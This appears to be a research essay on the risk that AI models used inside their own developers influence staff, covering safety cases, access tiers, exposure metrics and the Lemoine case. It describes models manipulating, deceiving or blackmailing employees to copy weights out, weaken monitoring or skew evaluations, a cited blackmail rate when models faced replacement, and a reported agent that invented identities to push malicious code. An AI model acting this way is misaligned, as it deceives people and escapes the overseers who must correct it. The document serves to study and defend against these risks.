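# AI company staff as users of their own models: assessing and limiting the risk of influence

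## Why staff who use their own models need a separate safety argument

Companies that develop advanced AI models also use them internally, often well before anyone outside can. Engineers write code with the newest model, researchers run experiments with it, and managers ask it for analysis. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to appear there first. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in house for at least six weeks before announcing it.

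Some of these internal users have unusual power because they control the model's weights (the learned numbers that allow anyone with a copy to run and alter the model), the training systems, the safety tests, or the decision to release. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims contrary to those of its developer or users, might lack the technical skill to cause a catastrophe on its own but still cause one by influencing one of these people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misaligned" more broadly, for any propensity to behave against the intentions of developers, users or society. The narrower sense matters here because a model with no aim of its own would have no reason to recruit an employee.

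### Safety cases and the way round technical inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that using a given AI system in a given setting is acceptably safe. Its main claim is about some outcome and is ideally quantified. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a model will not copy its own weights out of the company, with a probability of at most one in a million per year. The main claim is supported by narrower claims, one for each route to the outcome, and each needs its own evidence. If a route is missing, the main claim fails, however good the evidence on the other routes is.

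In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the available arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", even if it tried. A control argument is that the system could cause one, but the measures around it would prevent this. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe despite those measures, but won't because it behaves well. A deference argument relies on the word of credible AI advisers. Inability is the most comfortable argument to rely on, because a reviewer who accepts it need not judge what the model is inclined to do.

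Showing that a model cannot break through the network defences around its weights does not show that the weights are safe from the model. If an engineer has permission to copy the weights, a model that can deceive, persuade or frighten that engineer does not need to hack anything. Poor performance on hacking tasks is little evidence that a model would also be poor at manipulating staff. Dassanayake and colleagues therefore divide the weight-copying claim in two, with one part covering escape through cyber attack and the other covering escape through manipulation of staff.

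METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It judged that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. An administrator willing to exempt a few machines from monitoring would supply some of those means.

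Companies have begun to make safety arguments that cover internal use of their models. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by the models was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that conclusion from outside the company. The risk that models cause harm by influencing people has had less attention. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) notes that Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 lists social engineering as a possible contributing factor in several risk pathways, and that METR's 2026 report mentions persuasion-based threats without exploring them.

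### Leverage, exposure and susceptibility

Whether a given employee matters to the safety case depends on three properties, and it is easy to run them together.

Leverage is how much harm a person's position would let them cause or permit, alone or with others. A security engineer who can authorise a transfer of model weights has a lot, while a recruiter at the same company has little, even if they use the model all day.

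Exposure is how much, for how long and in what form a person deals with the model. A researcher who works for months with an unreleased model that remembers their earlier conversations has high exposure, while a board member who reads a monthly summary that the same model drafted has low exposure.

Susceptibility is the chance that the model influences a person with a given exposure to act against the company's or the public's interest. For example, two engineers may have the same job and use the model for the same number of hours, but one believes that the model suffers and would quietly help it, while the other would forward the conversation to the security team. The definition holds exposure fixed because repeated exposure wears people down, and someone who dismisses a strange suggestion once may not dismiss the fiftieth.

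Levy and colleagues think a junior employee might be easier to persuade than a senior one, though persuading the senior one could do considerably more damage. A safety case that reports only the average susceptibility of staff, or only the number of people with access to weights, omits most of what a reviewer needs.

### The argument for public deployment, and what fails inside the company

A developer that releases a model to the public can make a fairly good argument that the model's influence over users will not lead to catastrophe, even while admitting that it sometimes talks people into bad decisions.

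1. Very susceptible people are rare. Few users would take a drastic, harmful step because a model urged it.
2. Well-placed people are rare. Few users could cause or permit a catastrophe if they did take such a step.
3. The two traits do not go together. Well-placed people are no more susceptible than others, and perhaps less.
4. The model meets its users more or less by chance. It cannot pick out the rare person who has both traits, and it spends no more time with that person than with anyone else.
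5. So people who are both susceptible and well placed are rarer still, and the chance that the model finds and moves one of them is very small.

To use invented figures, if one user in ten thousand is susceptible enough, one in a hundred thousand is well placed, and the two traits are independent, then about one user in a billion has both. This argument covers only disasters that require somebody's access. Susceptible users may still come to harm themselves.

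Even for the public, the premise that a model meets susceptible people only by chance is weaker than it looks. Dassanayake and colleagues cite an experiment by Williams and others in which models optimised for user feedback learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with the rest. Such a model does better than chance at finding people it can manipulate, though those people would still have to hold the right jobs.

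The premise that well-placed people are rare is false inside the company. Delaney and colleagues list what internal models and the employees who use them can often reach: training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, model weights, security controls and proprietary code. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal users may in some cases rewrite the system prompt, adjust the model's behavioural guidelines or change how it connects to other tools, none of which an ordinary customer can do. Some staff have more leverage than others, which is why companies divide them into access tiers. But nearly all staff have some, compared with a tiny fraction of the public. Even an engineer with no authority over the weights may well review the code that protects them.

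Staff are also exposed to models differently from customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers as increasingly reliant on highly capable models for machine learning engineering and AI research. An employee may ask a model day after day whether an experiment worked, while a customer may only ask it for a recipe. Useful answers build trust, and many of Levy and colleagues' scenarios start with a period of reliable help before anything goes wrong.

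The model can also have information about its internal users. An agent that reads a company's documents and code reviews may be able to work out who approves what. Dassanayake and colleagues want developers to test whether models have this information, including the organisational structure and the administrative privileges of staff.

Independence is harder to judge. The people with the widest permissions are probably often among the first to try a new model, in which case the staff with the most leverage also tend to be the most exposed. Colleagues also share a model, deadlines and many opinions, so an argument that persuades one may persuade others. The safety argument for public users treats them as separate draws from a large population, which does not describe a research team.

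The evidence may also describe a different model from the one staff use. Delaney and colleagues point out that insiders may use helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Good behaviour in the released product does not automatically carry over to these models.

The only premise left from the safety argument for the public is that very susceptible people are rare. This may be true of AI company staff, and it also helps that a company has far fewer employees than customers. But the argument for staff depends almost entirely on this premise, while the argument for the public rested on several, so a reviewer should want direct evidence for it.

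Internal users also include the people who review safety cases. If a manager approves a deployment based on a safety case that the model helped write, the model's influence on that manager could have very large consequences. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent without supporting real human understanding. They also include attacks on the assurance process itself among the routes to harm.

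### How the concern took shape in 2025

METR's short essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release suits products whose main risk falls on the customer, such as cars and children's toys, but that a powerful model can endanger outsiders before it is released. METR named theft of the model, misuse by employees, and a model that pursues unintended goals. Such a model might sabotage research, copy out its weights or "gather human supporters via persuasion or coercion". That last phrase is the essay's only mention of influence over staff, and METR gives no evidence for how likely it is. METR asked companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use and to strengthen internal monitoring. The essay is most useful for its point that a test run after months of internal use cannot protect anyone during those months.

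In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues argued more fully that misaligned models are likely to try to manipulate employees, that these attempts would often succeed against a company without targeted defences, and that success could be catastrophic.

The case for expecting models to try to manipulate staff rests partly on incentives. Almost any aim that conflicts with the company's is easier to pursue with more access and less oversight, and security researchers regularly describe people as the weakest link in a system. The evidence cited for willingness is Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. However, the incentive argument applies only if a model is already misaligned, and scenarios built around a threat to the model don't show how often it would attempt manipulation during ordinary office work. Levy and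 colleagues, who take the threat seriously, still expect leading models to have an extremely low propensity to manipulate by default.

Dassanayake and colleagues support the claim about success with experiments on persuasion. GPT-4 did better than human opponents in 64% of structured debates. GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat financially motivated humans at steering quiz-takers towards both right and wrong answers. They also point to features of the workplace: competitive pressure that a model can invoke to justify a shortcut, and technical work that leaves colleagues unable to check each other's claims. A sceptical reviewer might fairly reply that the experiments are limited evidence, since changing a quiz answer carries little risk for the participant, while disabling a safeguard could end an employee's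 career. Dassanayake and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet tested a model trying to get a person to disable oversight or hand over weights.

The claim about catastrophe involves two possible paths. In one, an employee helps the weights leave the company, and the model then copies itself and gathers resources without supervision. In the other, months of slanted advice make careful testing seem overcautious, and staff agree to weaker safeguards. The first path requires several further steps after the weights leave, any of which could fail. The second would be very hard to tell apart from an honest disagreement about how much testing is enough. Dassanayake and colleagues reply that with stakes this high, even modest probabilities deserve attention. That is a sound reason to investigate, but it gives a reviewer no way to decide when the probability is low enough.

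They thought the systems of mid-2025 were unlikely to be capable of advanced manipulation attacks, and that safety cases could therefore rely for the time being on the models' inability to carry them out.

That is now in doubt. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent invented online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer for approval, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone. The attempt was sustained, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards, and it cannot say how far the agent believed the people were real. The refusal is also weak evidence of how employees would respond, because the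 maintainer was dealing with strangers, while an employee deals with an assistant that has been right for months. A developer who wants to claim that a 2026 model lacks this ability needs to test that model. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example, a standard of 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than one in a thousand attempts at each task. Even that rate could yield a success somewhere in a large workforce if attempts were frequent.

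### Influenced, malicious and self-serving employees

An influenced employee is an internal user who serves the model's ends, knowingly or not. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a person who gives in to blackmail, a person who accepts a bribe, and a person who helps the model in good faith after becoming convinced that it deserves moral consideration and freedom. An engineer who approves a harmful change because the model misdescribed it also counts, and may never learn that the description was wrong.

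A malicious employee, such as someone who steals model weights to sell to a foreign government, has a harmful purpose that did not come from the model. The same is true of an employee who misuses a model for private ends, for example by using a helpful-only version to commit fraud. Both would have the same motive even if the model were perfectly aligned.

Real cases will sometimes fit more than one of these categories. An employee who takes a bribe from a model, for example, is serving both the model and themselves. Following a model's advice is not a sign of influence in this sense if the advice was good for the company. Documents also differ in scope, which matters when a reviewer compares them. Levy and colleagues study only misleading or manipulative communication and leave out incentives such as bribery, whereas Dassanayake and colleagues include incentives. A safety case that uses the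 narrower scope does not address blackmail.

The usual division of internal risk, into autonomous misbehaviour by AI and insider threats, makes it easy to miss an employee whom a model has influenced. Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies report on the two separately and cover means, motive and opportunity for each. They define insider threats as the risk that people with authorised access misuse it. Their guide asks about defences against social engineering, but its evidence on an insider's motive consists of security vetting, records of past violations and insider-risk statistics, and a model may win over an employee who had no motive when the company vetted them.

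## Who the internal users are, what they can reach and how much they use the model

To estimate how likely a model is to influence staff, a company first needs a list of the staff concerned. An organisation chart is a poor place to start because job titles rarely show what someone can do to a model. One research engineer may be able to start a large training run, while another with the same title can only read the results.

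### Drawing up the list of people

Starting from the harm works better. The person writing the safety case can list the actions that would most help a misaligned model, such as copying its weights out of the company, changing the data that trains its successor, switching off monitoring, misreporting a safety test or approving a release too early. The company's access records show which accounts can perform each action, and its procedures show whose agreement each action needs. The list of people then includes everyone who uses those accounts or whose agreement is needed.

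Listing only the people who have permission today misses those who could get it tomorrow. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, defines "sophisticated insiders" as those with standing access to systems that process model weights, plus those who can request time-limited access to them. "Sophisticated" here refers to permissions, so a junior engineer who has never asked for access but could do so belongs to the group. Anthropic adds that its current standard of weight security does not cover such insiders, so a safety case can't cite that standard as protection against an influenced employee in this group.

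Administrators who grant access and managers who can exempt a team from a rule also belong on the list. Some people have informal power. For example, an executive's chief of staff may have no access to any model system but still write the summary the executive bases a decision on.

AI agents act with permissions that somebody gave them, so an employee's entry in the list should include what their agents can do. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the risk pathways the company considered, but it had no permission to manage access controls. A model in that position would gain a good deal by influencing an administrator who had that permission.

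A second list, of who uses the model, is needed because many people with leverage may not have access to the newest one. Stix and colleagues call permission to use a model before its external release "privileged access". They expect companies to grant it to the whole company, possibly including contractors, depending on their contracts and confidentiality agreements; to selected teams, chosen for expertise, seniority or security clearance; or to a few people, such as the chief executive and the board. They also include outsiders, namely government partners, testers whom the company invites to attack the model, and artists in early-access programmes. Stix and colleagues had little public information about actual practice, so these are possibilities rather than findings.

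Narrow access reduces the number of people a model could influence, but also the number who might notice that something is wrong. Stix and colleagues warn that it also weakens accountability. If only five executives can use a model, few people are exposed to it, but those few have enormous power, and no ordinary engineer sees the model's advice and can notice if it is odd. A reviewer should check who is on a short list of users before counting it as a safeguard.

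### What one person can do alone

The table below is a template for access tiers, which are groups of internal users with the same permissions. Permissions differ between companies, and one person may belong to several tiers.

| Access tier | What one person could do alone | What usually needs others |
|---|---|---|
| General staff | Pass on internal information, repeat the model's claims to colleagues, or fail to report strange behaviour | Any change to models, shared code or safety tests |
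| Engineers who can merge code | Write a flawed change, approve a colleague's flawed change, or run agents with their own permissions | Getting their own change into shared code, if a second person must review it |
| People who can reach weights | Use the weights inside approved systems, or approve a colleague's request for access | Obtaining new access, if a second person must approve it |
| People who run training | Choose data, settings and rewards for their own experiments | Starting the largest runs or changing the shared training system |
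| People who run safety tests | Choose test cases, discard runs as faulty, interpret unclear results and word the summary | Changing the pass mark or signing off the final assessment |
| People who decide on release | Set deadlines, stop asking for further tests or accept a weak argument | Formal approval, if a committee or board shares the decision |
| Contractors | Mislabel training data or misreport test results within their assignment | Most changes to company systems |
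| Outside evaluators with early access | Decide what to test and how to describe it, or disclose what they learned about safeguards | Any change to company systems, and sometimes publication |

The "if" clauses in the last column refer to a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to approve a sensitive action. A company may enforce this rule in software, state it only in a policy, or not have it at all. Anthropic reports that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources, and that humans review code before it enters shared codebases. This review covers most of the important code for model development and infrastructure, but only some research code. A researcher's private analysis script may therefore determine how an experiment's results look without any colleague having read it.

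Even where a rule does apply, a person's leverage includes what they can do with others. An engineer persuaded by a model can present its argument to the second approver as their own. The approver then hears it from a colleague they trust and may not know it came from the model. The list should therefore record who normally approves whose requests, and whether the approver would look at the evidence or take the colleague's word for it.

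The contractor tier needs splitting by assignment. A contractor who labels a few hundred examples a week has little leverage, while one who administers cloud accounts may have more than most permanent staff.

Outside evaluators may know a great deal about a company's systems even if they have no permissions over them. One METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat the automated system Anthropic uses to monitor its models' work. Someone who does this learns where the safeguards are weak. Evaluators can also lend credibility to a company's conclusions, but the value of their support depends on how free they are to disagree in public. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, Anthropic held a general right to veto publication because the two organisations were still piloting the process. METR says that nothing was redacted, and that in future it wants to limit such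 rights to removing sensitive information.

### Leverage over evidence

Some employees have leverage even if they cannot alter any system, because others rely on their judgment of what a model can do. If that judgment is wrong, the company may approve a dangerous model while following all its own rules.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 shows how few people this can involve. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned goals. Automated tests could no longer determine whether the model had reached the threshold, because Opus 4.6 already scored near the top on most of them. In the system card, which reports on the model's testing, Anthropic wrote that its determination "rests primarily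 on an internal survey of Anthropic staff". None of the 16 participants believed that better tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months.

The same staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread must come from differences in their work, but it is also a reason not to treat these 16 estimates as precise.

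METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic reported a unanimous result only after contacting five of the 16 participants, who had first given answers other than "unlikely". Anthropic says they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR concluded that it would be more accurate to report that person separately from the 15 who thought the threshold unlikely.

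METR had other objections to the questionnaire. The lowest answer was a chance below 50%, so respondents who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was 1%. Respondents read at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also worried that contacting only the people with the more alarming answers could skew the results, though it saw no reason in the summaries it received to suspect strong pressure. Its earlier research on AI and programmers' productivity also led it to doubt that people judge such effects accurately.

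Nobody has suggested that Opus 4.6 influenced these answers, but the example shows where influence would matter. One influenced respondent could have changed little, because a single alarmed colleague would still have broken the unanimity. The person who wrote the answer options, or who decided which replies needed a follow-up, could have affected the whole finding. Respondents presumably learned much of what they knew about the model by working with it, so if it deliberately underperformed in daily work, it might mislead many of them at once. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 considers this unlikely for the technical tests, because training rewarded the model for doing well on similar tasks. This is reasonable, but it applies less clearly to the skills that staff found lacking, such as managing a week of ambiguous work.

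A wrong answer would also have mattered less than it might have. Anthropic called its finding more tenuous than for any earlier model but still published the *Sabotage Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from this model automating research was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of such automation. A reviewer deciding on internal use would not have had those months of public use, and at that stage the judgment of a few employees may be most of the evidence.

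Anthropic also lists reports from ordinary staff among its safeguards for Opus 4.6. Employees can report surprising or concerning behaviour through the product and in internal chat channels, but Anthropic put only modest effort into checking how reliable these reports are. An employee who has come to sympathise with a model, or who accepts its explanation for something odd, may not report what they saw, and nobody will notice that a report is missing.

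For Mythos Preview, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, partly to check that the Claude models grading it had not deliberately overlooked bad behaviour. Others read about 50 work sessions a week that automated filters had flagged as suspicious. When staff find strange behaviour, they discuss it in the company's chat system and decide how much to investigate it. Anthropic says humans do most of this research and discuss it at least partly in person, which makes it harder for a model to tamper with the discussion.

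A safety case can show this kind of leverage by recording, for each important finding, who chose the question, who read the raw results, who settled the doubtful cases and who wrote the conclusion. If one person did all four, the finding depends on that person, however many people signed the final document.

### Measuring exposure

Exposure is easier to measure than leverage because companies can log most use of their models. The difficulty lies in choosing what to count.

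The simplest measure of staff exposure is how long they had the model before release. A company should record the date on which each access tier got the model, since a small team may have used it for weeks before everyone else. For a safety case, the total time matters less than which tests had been completed by each date. If a test of the model's influence over people finished in week five, staff who got the model in week one had already used it for a month. Exposure also continues after release, since staff may keep using the same model for months.

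Companies more often publish the share of code that their models write. Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 report that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, but that figure is too old to describe current practice. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting his company's share at about 90%. Anthropic's own *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives more than 80% of merged code for May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The later figure is lower, probably because the two count different things. Neither directly measures the model's contact with people, because a model could write 80% of the code whether engineers read every line or only the titles of the changes.

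OpenAI has described its use in terms of tasks. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. By this it means a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. At each intervention, an employee reads the agent's account of a problem and decides what to do, so a reviewer would learn more from the rate and content of interventions than from the number of finished tasks.

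The number of agents running is informative only when divided by the number of people supervising them, because one engineer with twenty agents cannot follow each as closely as an engineer with two. Some agents also direct other agents, so the employee may deal only with the top agent and read its summary of what the rest did. A company could report the typical and highest number of agents per supervisor in each tier, and how long agents run between human checks.

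Companies should separately count the work that staff accept without review. According to Anthropic, staff usually review what Mythos Preview produces, and no critical part of the company's research depends on trusting the model without human checks. Anthropic says staff do this because they know the model's common faults, such as insecure code and overstated research results. That is a sensible explanation of why staff would review the work, but "usually" leaves room for exceptions, and a tired reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. Useful measures include how long a change is open before it is approved, relative to its length, and the share of changes in which the reviewer asked for revisions. Neither measure proves that a review was careful, but very quick approval of a very long change is decent evidence that the review was careless.

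Staff may also be using several different models under one name. Anthropic refers to a version of Mythos Preview with limited refusals, and other companies use helpful-only models in research. Stix and colleagues note that some organisations may let internal users train their own variants, which are hard to track and which other staff may reuse without checking. Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, creates another version. A company should therefore record hours of use separately for each version.

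Access to company messages is easy to overlook. Anthropic lists sending internal messages among the communication channels open to both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and argues that monitoring by software and employees makes it hard to spread a complex plan that way. Messages also expose people to the model's output who haven't chosen to use it. A finance manager who never opens a chat window may read a project update that an agent wrote and a colleague forwarded. Counting the accounts that log in to the model would miss this manager. Labeling messages from agents would help, but the labels are lost when someone copies the text into an email.

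A company has to ask its staff how they feel about any of this, because usage logs don't record it. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 study of the company's own employees that combined a survey of 132 engineers and researchers, 53 long interviews, and data on the use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The study found that AI was radically changing software developers' work and that they felt both hopeful and concerned about the change. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, asked staff how their use divided between agents and conversation, what share of their work would involve Claude in a year's time, and how much they could then hand over completely.

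These questions would be useful in a safety case, but the study was about work and surveyed engineers and researchers. A safety version would have to include executives, security staff and the people who decide on release, and it would ask how often respondents had acted on model output they could not check.

Outsiders can obtain this kind of information if companies cooperate. For its *Progress Report* (2026) on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had access to the most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how the companies used them. The study covered the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring, not how much contact each group of employees had with them. But if four competing companies could share how they use their models with an outside evaluator, they could presumably also share how that use is spread across access tiers.

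### Whether automation lowers exposure

As agents work for longer without help, employees exchange fewer messages with each of them. An employee who once spent an afternoon in conversation with the model now writes one instruction and returns to finished work. This could limit the model's influence, since each agent has fewer chances to flatter, argue or build a relationship.

The August 2025 study appears to show this change in progress. According to third-party notes on it, also titled *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, human turns per task fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August, while the longest run of actions that Claude Code took without human input rose from 9.8 to 21.2. Tasks became somewhat more complex, and building new features grew from 14.3% to 36.9% of use. These numbers come from one company and from models that are now old. By April 2026, Anthropic was describing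 Mythos Preview tasks that lasted hours or a day.

Fewer turns per task need not mean less contact in total. An engineer who handles ten tasks a day at 6.2 turns each exchanges 62 messages with the model. At twenty tasks and 4.1 turns each, the total is 82. These task counts are invented, but whatever the starting number, a drop from 6.2 to 4.1 turns still leaves total contact higher if the number of tasks grows by more than about half. Cheap and fast agents make such growth quite likely.

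The employee's role in each exchange also changes when the model works as an agent. In a long conversation about code, the engineer sees the intermediate steps and can object to any of them. After an agent has worked alone for six hours, the engineer sees a result and the agent's description of it. If the description is false, the engineer may approve harmful work with no change in their beliefs about AI or loyalty to the company. This can happen without charm or persuasion if the engineer believes the model about a technical detail, as they have correctly done many times before.

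The notes on Anthropic's study suggest that staff choose what to delegate partly by how easily they can verify the work and how little damage mistakes would do. But they also delegate tasks outside their own expertise, such as changes to unfamiliar code or in unfamiliar programming languages, where they are less able to tell whether the agent's account is right. The notes add that staff had come to ask Claude first about routine questions they once took to colleagues. An engineer who asks the model to explain code it wrote gets only the model's account, and a colleague who might have spotted a problem isn't consulted.

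The best counterargument is that frequent mistakes keep people alert. Anthropic relies on this when it says that its staff don't take Mythos Preview's claims at face value, and it is probably true of a model that regularly overstates its results. But this protection fades as models become more reliable, as Anthropic itself expects, and the wording of its reports has already changed slightly. In February 2026 the company said that no critical part of its research commonly ran on Claude alone "without frequent human participation and review". In April it said that no critical part relied on Claude without human review of the work. This may only be a change of wording, but people who review work afterwards have a different kind of contact with it from those who take part in it.

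Automation could also concentrate leverage in fewer people. If agents take over most of a team's work, the few people who remain approve everything the whole team used to produce, with fewer colleagues to consult. Stix and colleagues describe internal models that eventually act as virtual workers and replace entire teams. In that extreme case, hardly anyone would be exposed to the model's influence, but the model would also need to convince very few people.

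Automation therefore probably lowers exposure to persuasion through long conversations, at least per agent, and raises exposure to false or slanted accounts of finished work. A single figure for hours of use would hide this change, because an engineer could spend half as long in conversation while approving ten times as much work based on the model's account of it. For each access tier, the safety case should report time spent in conversation with the model separately from the number and importance of decisions that rely on the model's account of its own work. For the most important decisions, it should also state whether anyone checked that account against something the model did not write.

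## Whether staff are easier or harder to influence than the public

A safety case needs an estimate of how susceptible staff are to influence, meaning how likely they are to do something they shouldn't if the model presses them to. Access records and usage logs can't provide this estimate, because they only show how much harm an employee could do and how much time they spend with a model. A company might take the rate for the general public and lower it, assuming that people who build models are harder to fool.

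Whether that is justified probably depends on the kind of influence. Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish incentives, such as bribes and threats; persuasion, which changes a person's beliefs or values through argument or emotion; and deception, which creates a false belief through a false statement or misleading omission. For example, an engineer who would report a bribe may still accept a false account of a failed test.

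### Why staff might resist better

Staff know a model's common faults, and Anthropic says this is why they review its work. Among kinds of influence, this knowledge helps most against deception, and only where staff can check the model's claims. It also helps more against a model's usual mistakes than against deliberate deception, because a misaligned model could be accurate for months and mislead only when it mattered. Knowing that models make things up does not help against a threat to reveal something true and embarrassing.

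Staff also expect tests, because researchers at these companies build scenarios to find out whether a model will lie or blackmail. An employee who receives a strange request from a model may therefore suspect an experiment and forward it to the team responsible. But the same suspicion could lead them to ignore the request, since in their experience strange behaviour has usually been part of an experiment. A company could find out which reaction is more common by planting a few strange requests in ordinary work and counting how many are reported.

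Finally, staff know that the company logs much of what they do and that colleagues review it. This should deter an employee who is considering a bribe, because they know that taking it would break the rules. It does little to deter an engineer who approves a harmful change believing it is harmless, or someone so convinced of a cause that they accept the punishment. A model that has learned of an employee's earlier breach can even exploit their fear of dismissal by threatening to reveal the breach.

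### Why staff might resist worse

The trust staff develop through daily use is a reasonable response to the model's good record, so it is hard to train people out of it. Most members of the public have much less experience with the model, and perhaps rely on it for less.

Dassanayake and colleagues expect a model to exploit competitive pressure, which rises and falls over time. At an AI company, deadlines often concern the model itself, so the same employee may be more susceptible in the week before a launch than a month after it. A company that measures susceptibility in a quiet month could therefore get too low a figure.

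People may join AI companies because they already have strong beliefs about AI, and this reason is the hardest to assess. Some think AI could kill everyone, some think it will cure diseases, and some think the models may deserve moral consideration. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine a model that earns credibility by helping with safety research and then asks for wider access to speed it up. When researchers hesitate to switch off monitoring, the model tells them that every day of delay could mean preventable suffering. It eventually persuades them to let it examine its own weights, supposedly to find vulnerabilities.

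Someone who cared nothing for AI safety would not find this argument persuasive. A committed safety researcher might, or might be the first to recognise the trick. Dassanayake and colleagues also suggest that a few very ambitious employees might compromise security for extreme personal gain. All of this is conjecture, with no figures on how common such people are. But if strong beliefs make some employees more suspicious and others more sympathetic, employees could be as easy to influence as the public on average, while the most susceptible employees could be much easier to influence than the most susceptible members of the public.

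### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, came to believe that LaMDA, a language model the company was still developing, was a person. According to SciFi.radio, Lemoine's task was to talk to the model and find out whether it had picked up discriminatory or hateful language from the internet. This was safety testing, and it exposed him to the model mainly through long conversations.

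Lemoine told the press that LaMDA was like an "eight-year-old kid that happens to know physics". He wrote that over six months it had been very consistent about what it wanted and what it believed its rights were. He said it wanted, among other things, for Google to acknowledge it as an employee rather than as property.

Before going to the press, Lemoine and a collaborator gathered their evidence, including an interview with the model, and presented it inside Google to people including vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas. In the internal document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine made a more modest claim than the headlines did. He wrote that nobody could yet answer the question definitively but that it deserved to be taken seriously. By his account, quoted in Dazed, senior people "literally laughed in my face" and told him that Google did not take such concerns seriously.

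Lemoine then made his claims public. Pasanek dates the published interview to 11 June 2022. Two days later, Ivakhiv's *Sentience, LaMDA-style* (2022) reported that Google had placed Lemoine on administrative leave the week before for revealing trade secrets. The leave may have begun before the interview appeared, in which case it did not prevent publication. Google eventually dismissed him (Mind Matters News, *Can AI Ever Be Sentient?*, 2024). When Futurism interviewed him later, he still believed that some AI agents were sentient.

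Dazed called the publication a clear breach of Google's confidentiality policy. Lemoine replied to such criticism that he had shared a discussion he had had with one of his coworkers. He thought the secrecy was a large part of the problem, and complained that only a handful of people at Google treated LaMDA's consent as important.

Blake Lemoine's account is coherent. He noticed something he thought morally important, wrote it up with a caveat, raised it with his superiors and went outside the company only after they had, as he saw it, refused to consider it. Many people would want an employee to do the same about a dangerous chemical. There is no agreed test for whether a system like LaMDA has experiences, so a company writing a safety case should not treat his question as foolish. But it has to consider that he sincerely believed his claims and broke the company's rules for the model's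 sake, and that the next employee to do so might have access to more than conversations.

It is less clear that Lemoine was an influenced employee in the strict sense, because that requires a model with goals of its own. Lemoine kept asking LaMDA about its wishes, and it described them. He once asked when it first got a soul, which assumes that it has one, and LaMDA answered that the change had been gradual. A language model could well give that answer just by continuing the conversation plausibly, without any goal. If so, Lemoine's beliefs changed without anyone trying to change them, and a capable model that did try might have more success.

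The case shows that working at a leading AI company and testing a model as part of the job does not guarantee that someone will be resistant to its influence. It doesn't show how often staff are influenced, because we would need to know how many Google employees talked to LaMDA as much as Lemoine did, and how many reached the same conclusion but kept quiet. The case is famous because Lemoine publicised it, while an employee who quietly helped a model would probably not make the news. The case also doesn't show whether his job made him more susceptible, since he might have come to believe the same about a chatbot he used at home.

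Lemoine's superiors heard the argument from a colleague and were not persuaded. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that a model's argument spreads between employees. But if they really laughed it off, their reaction does not show how they would respond to an argument they found plausible.

### Whether expertise protects

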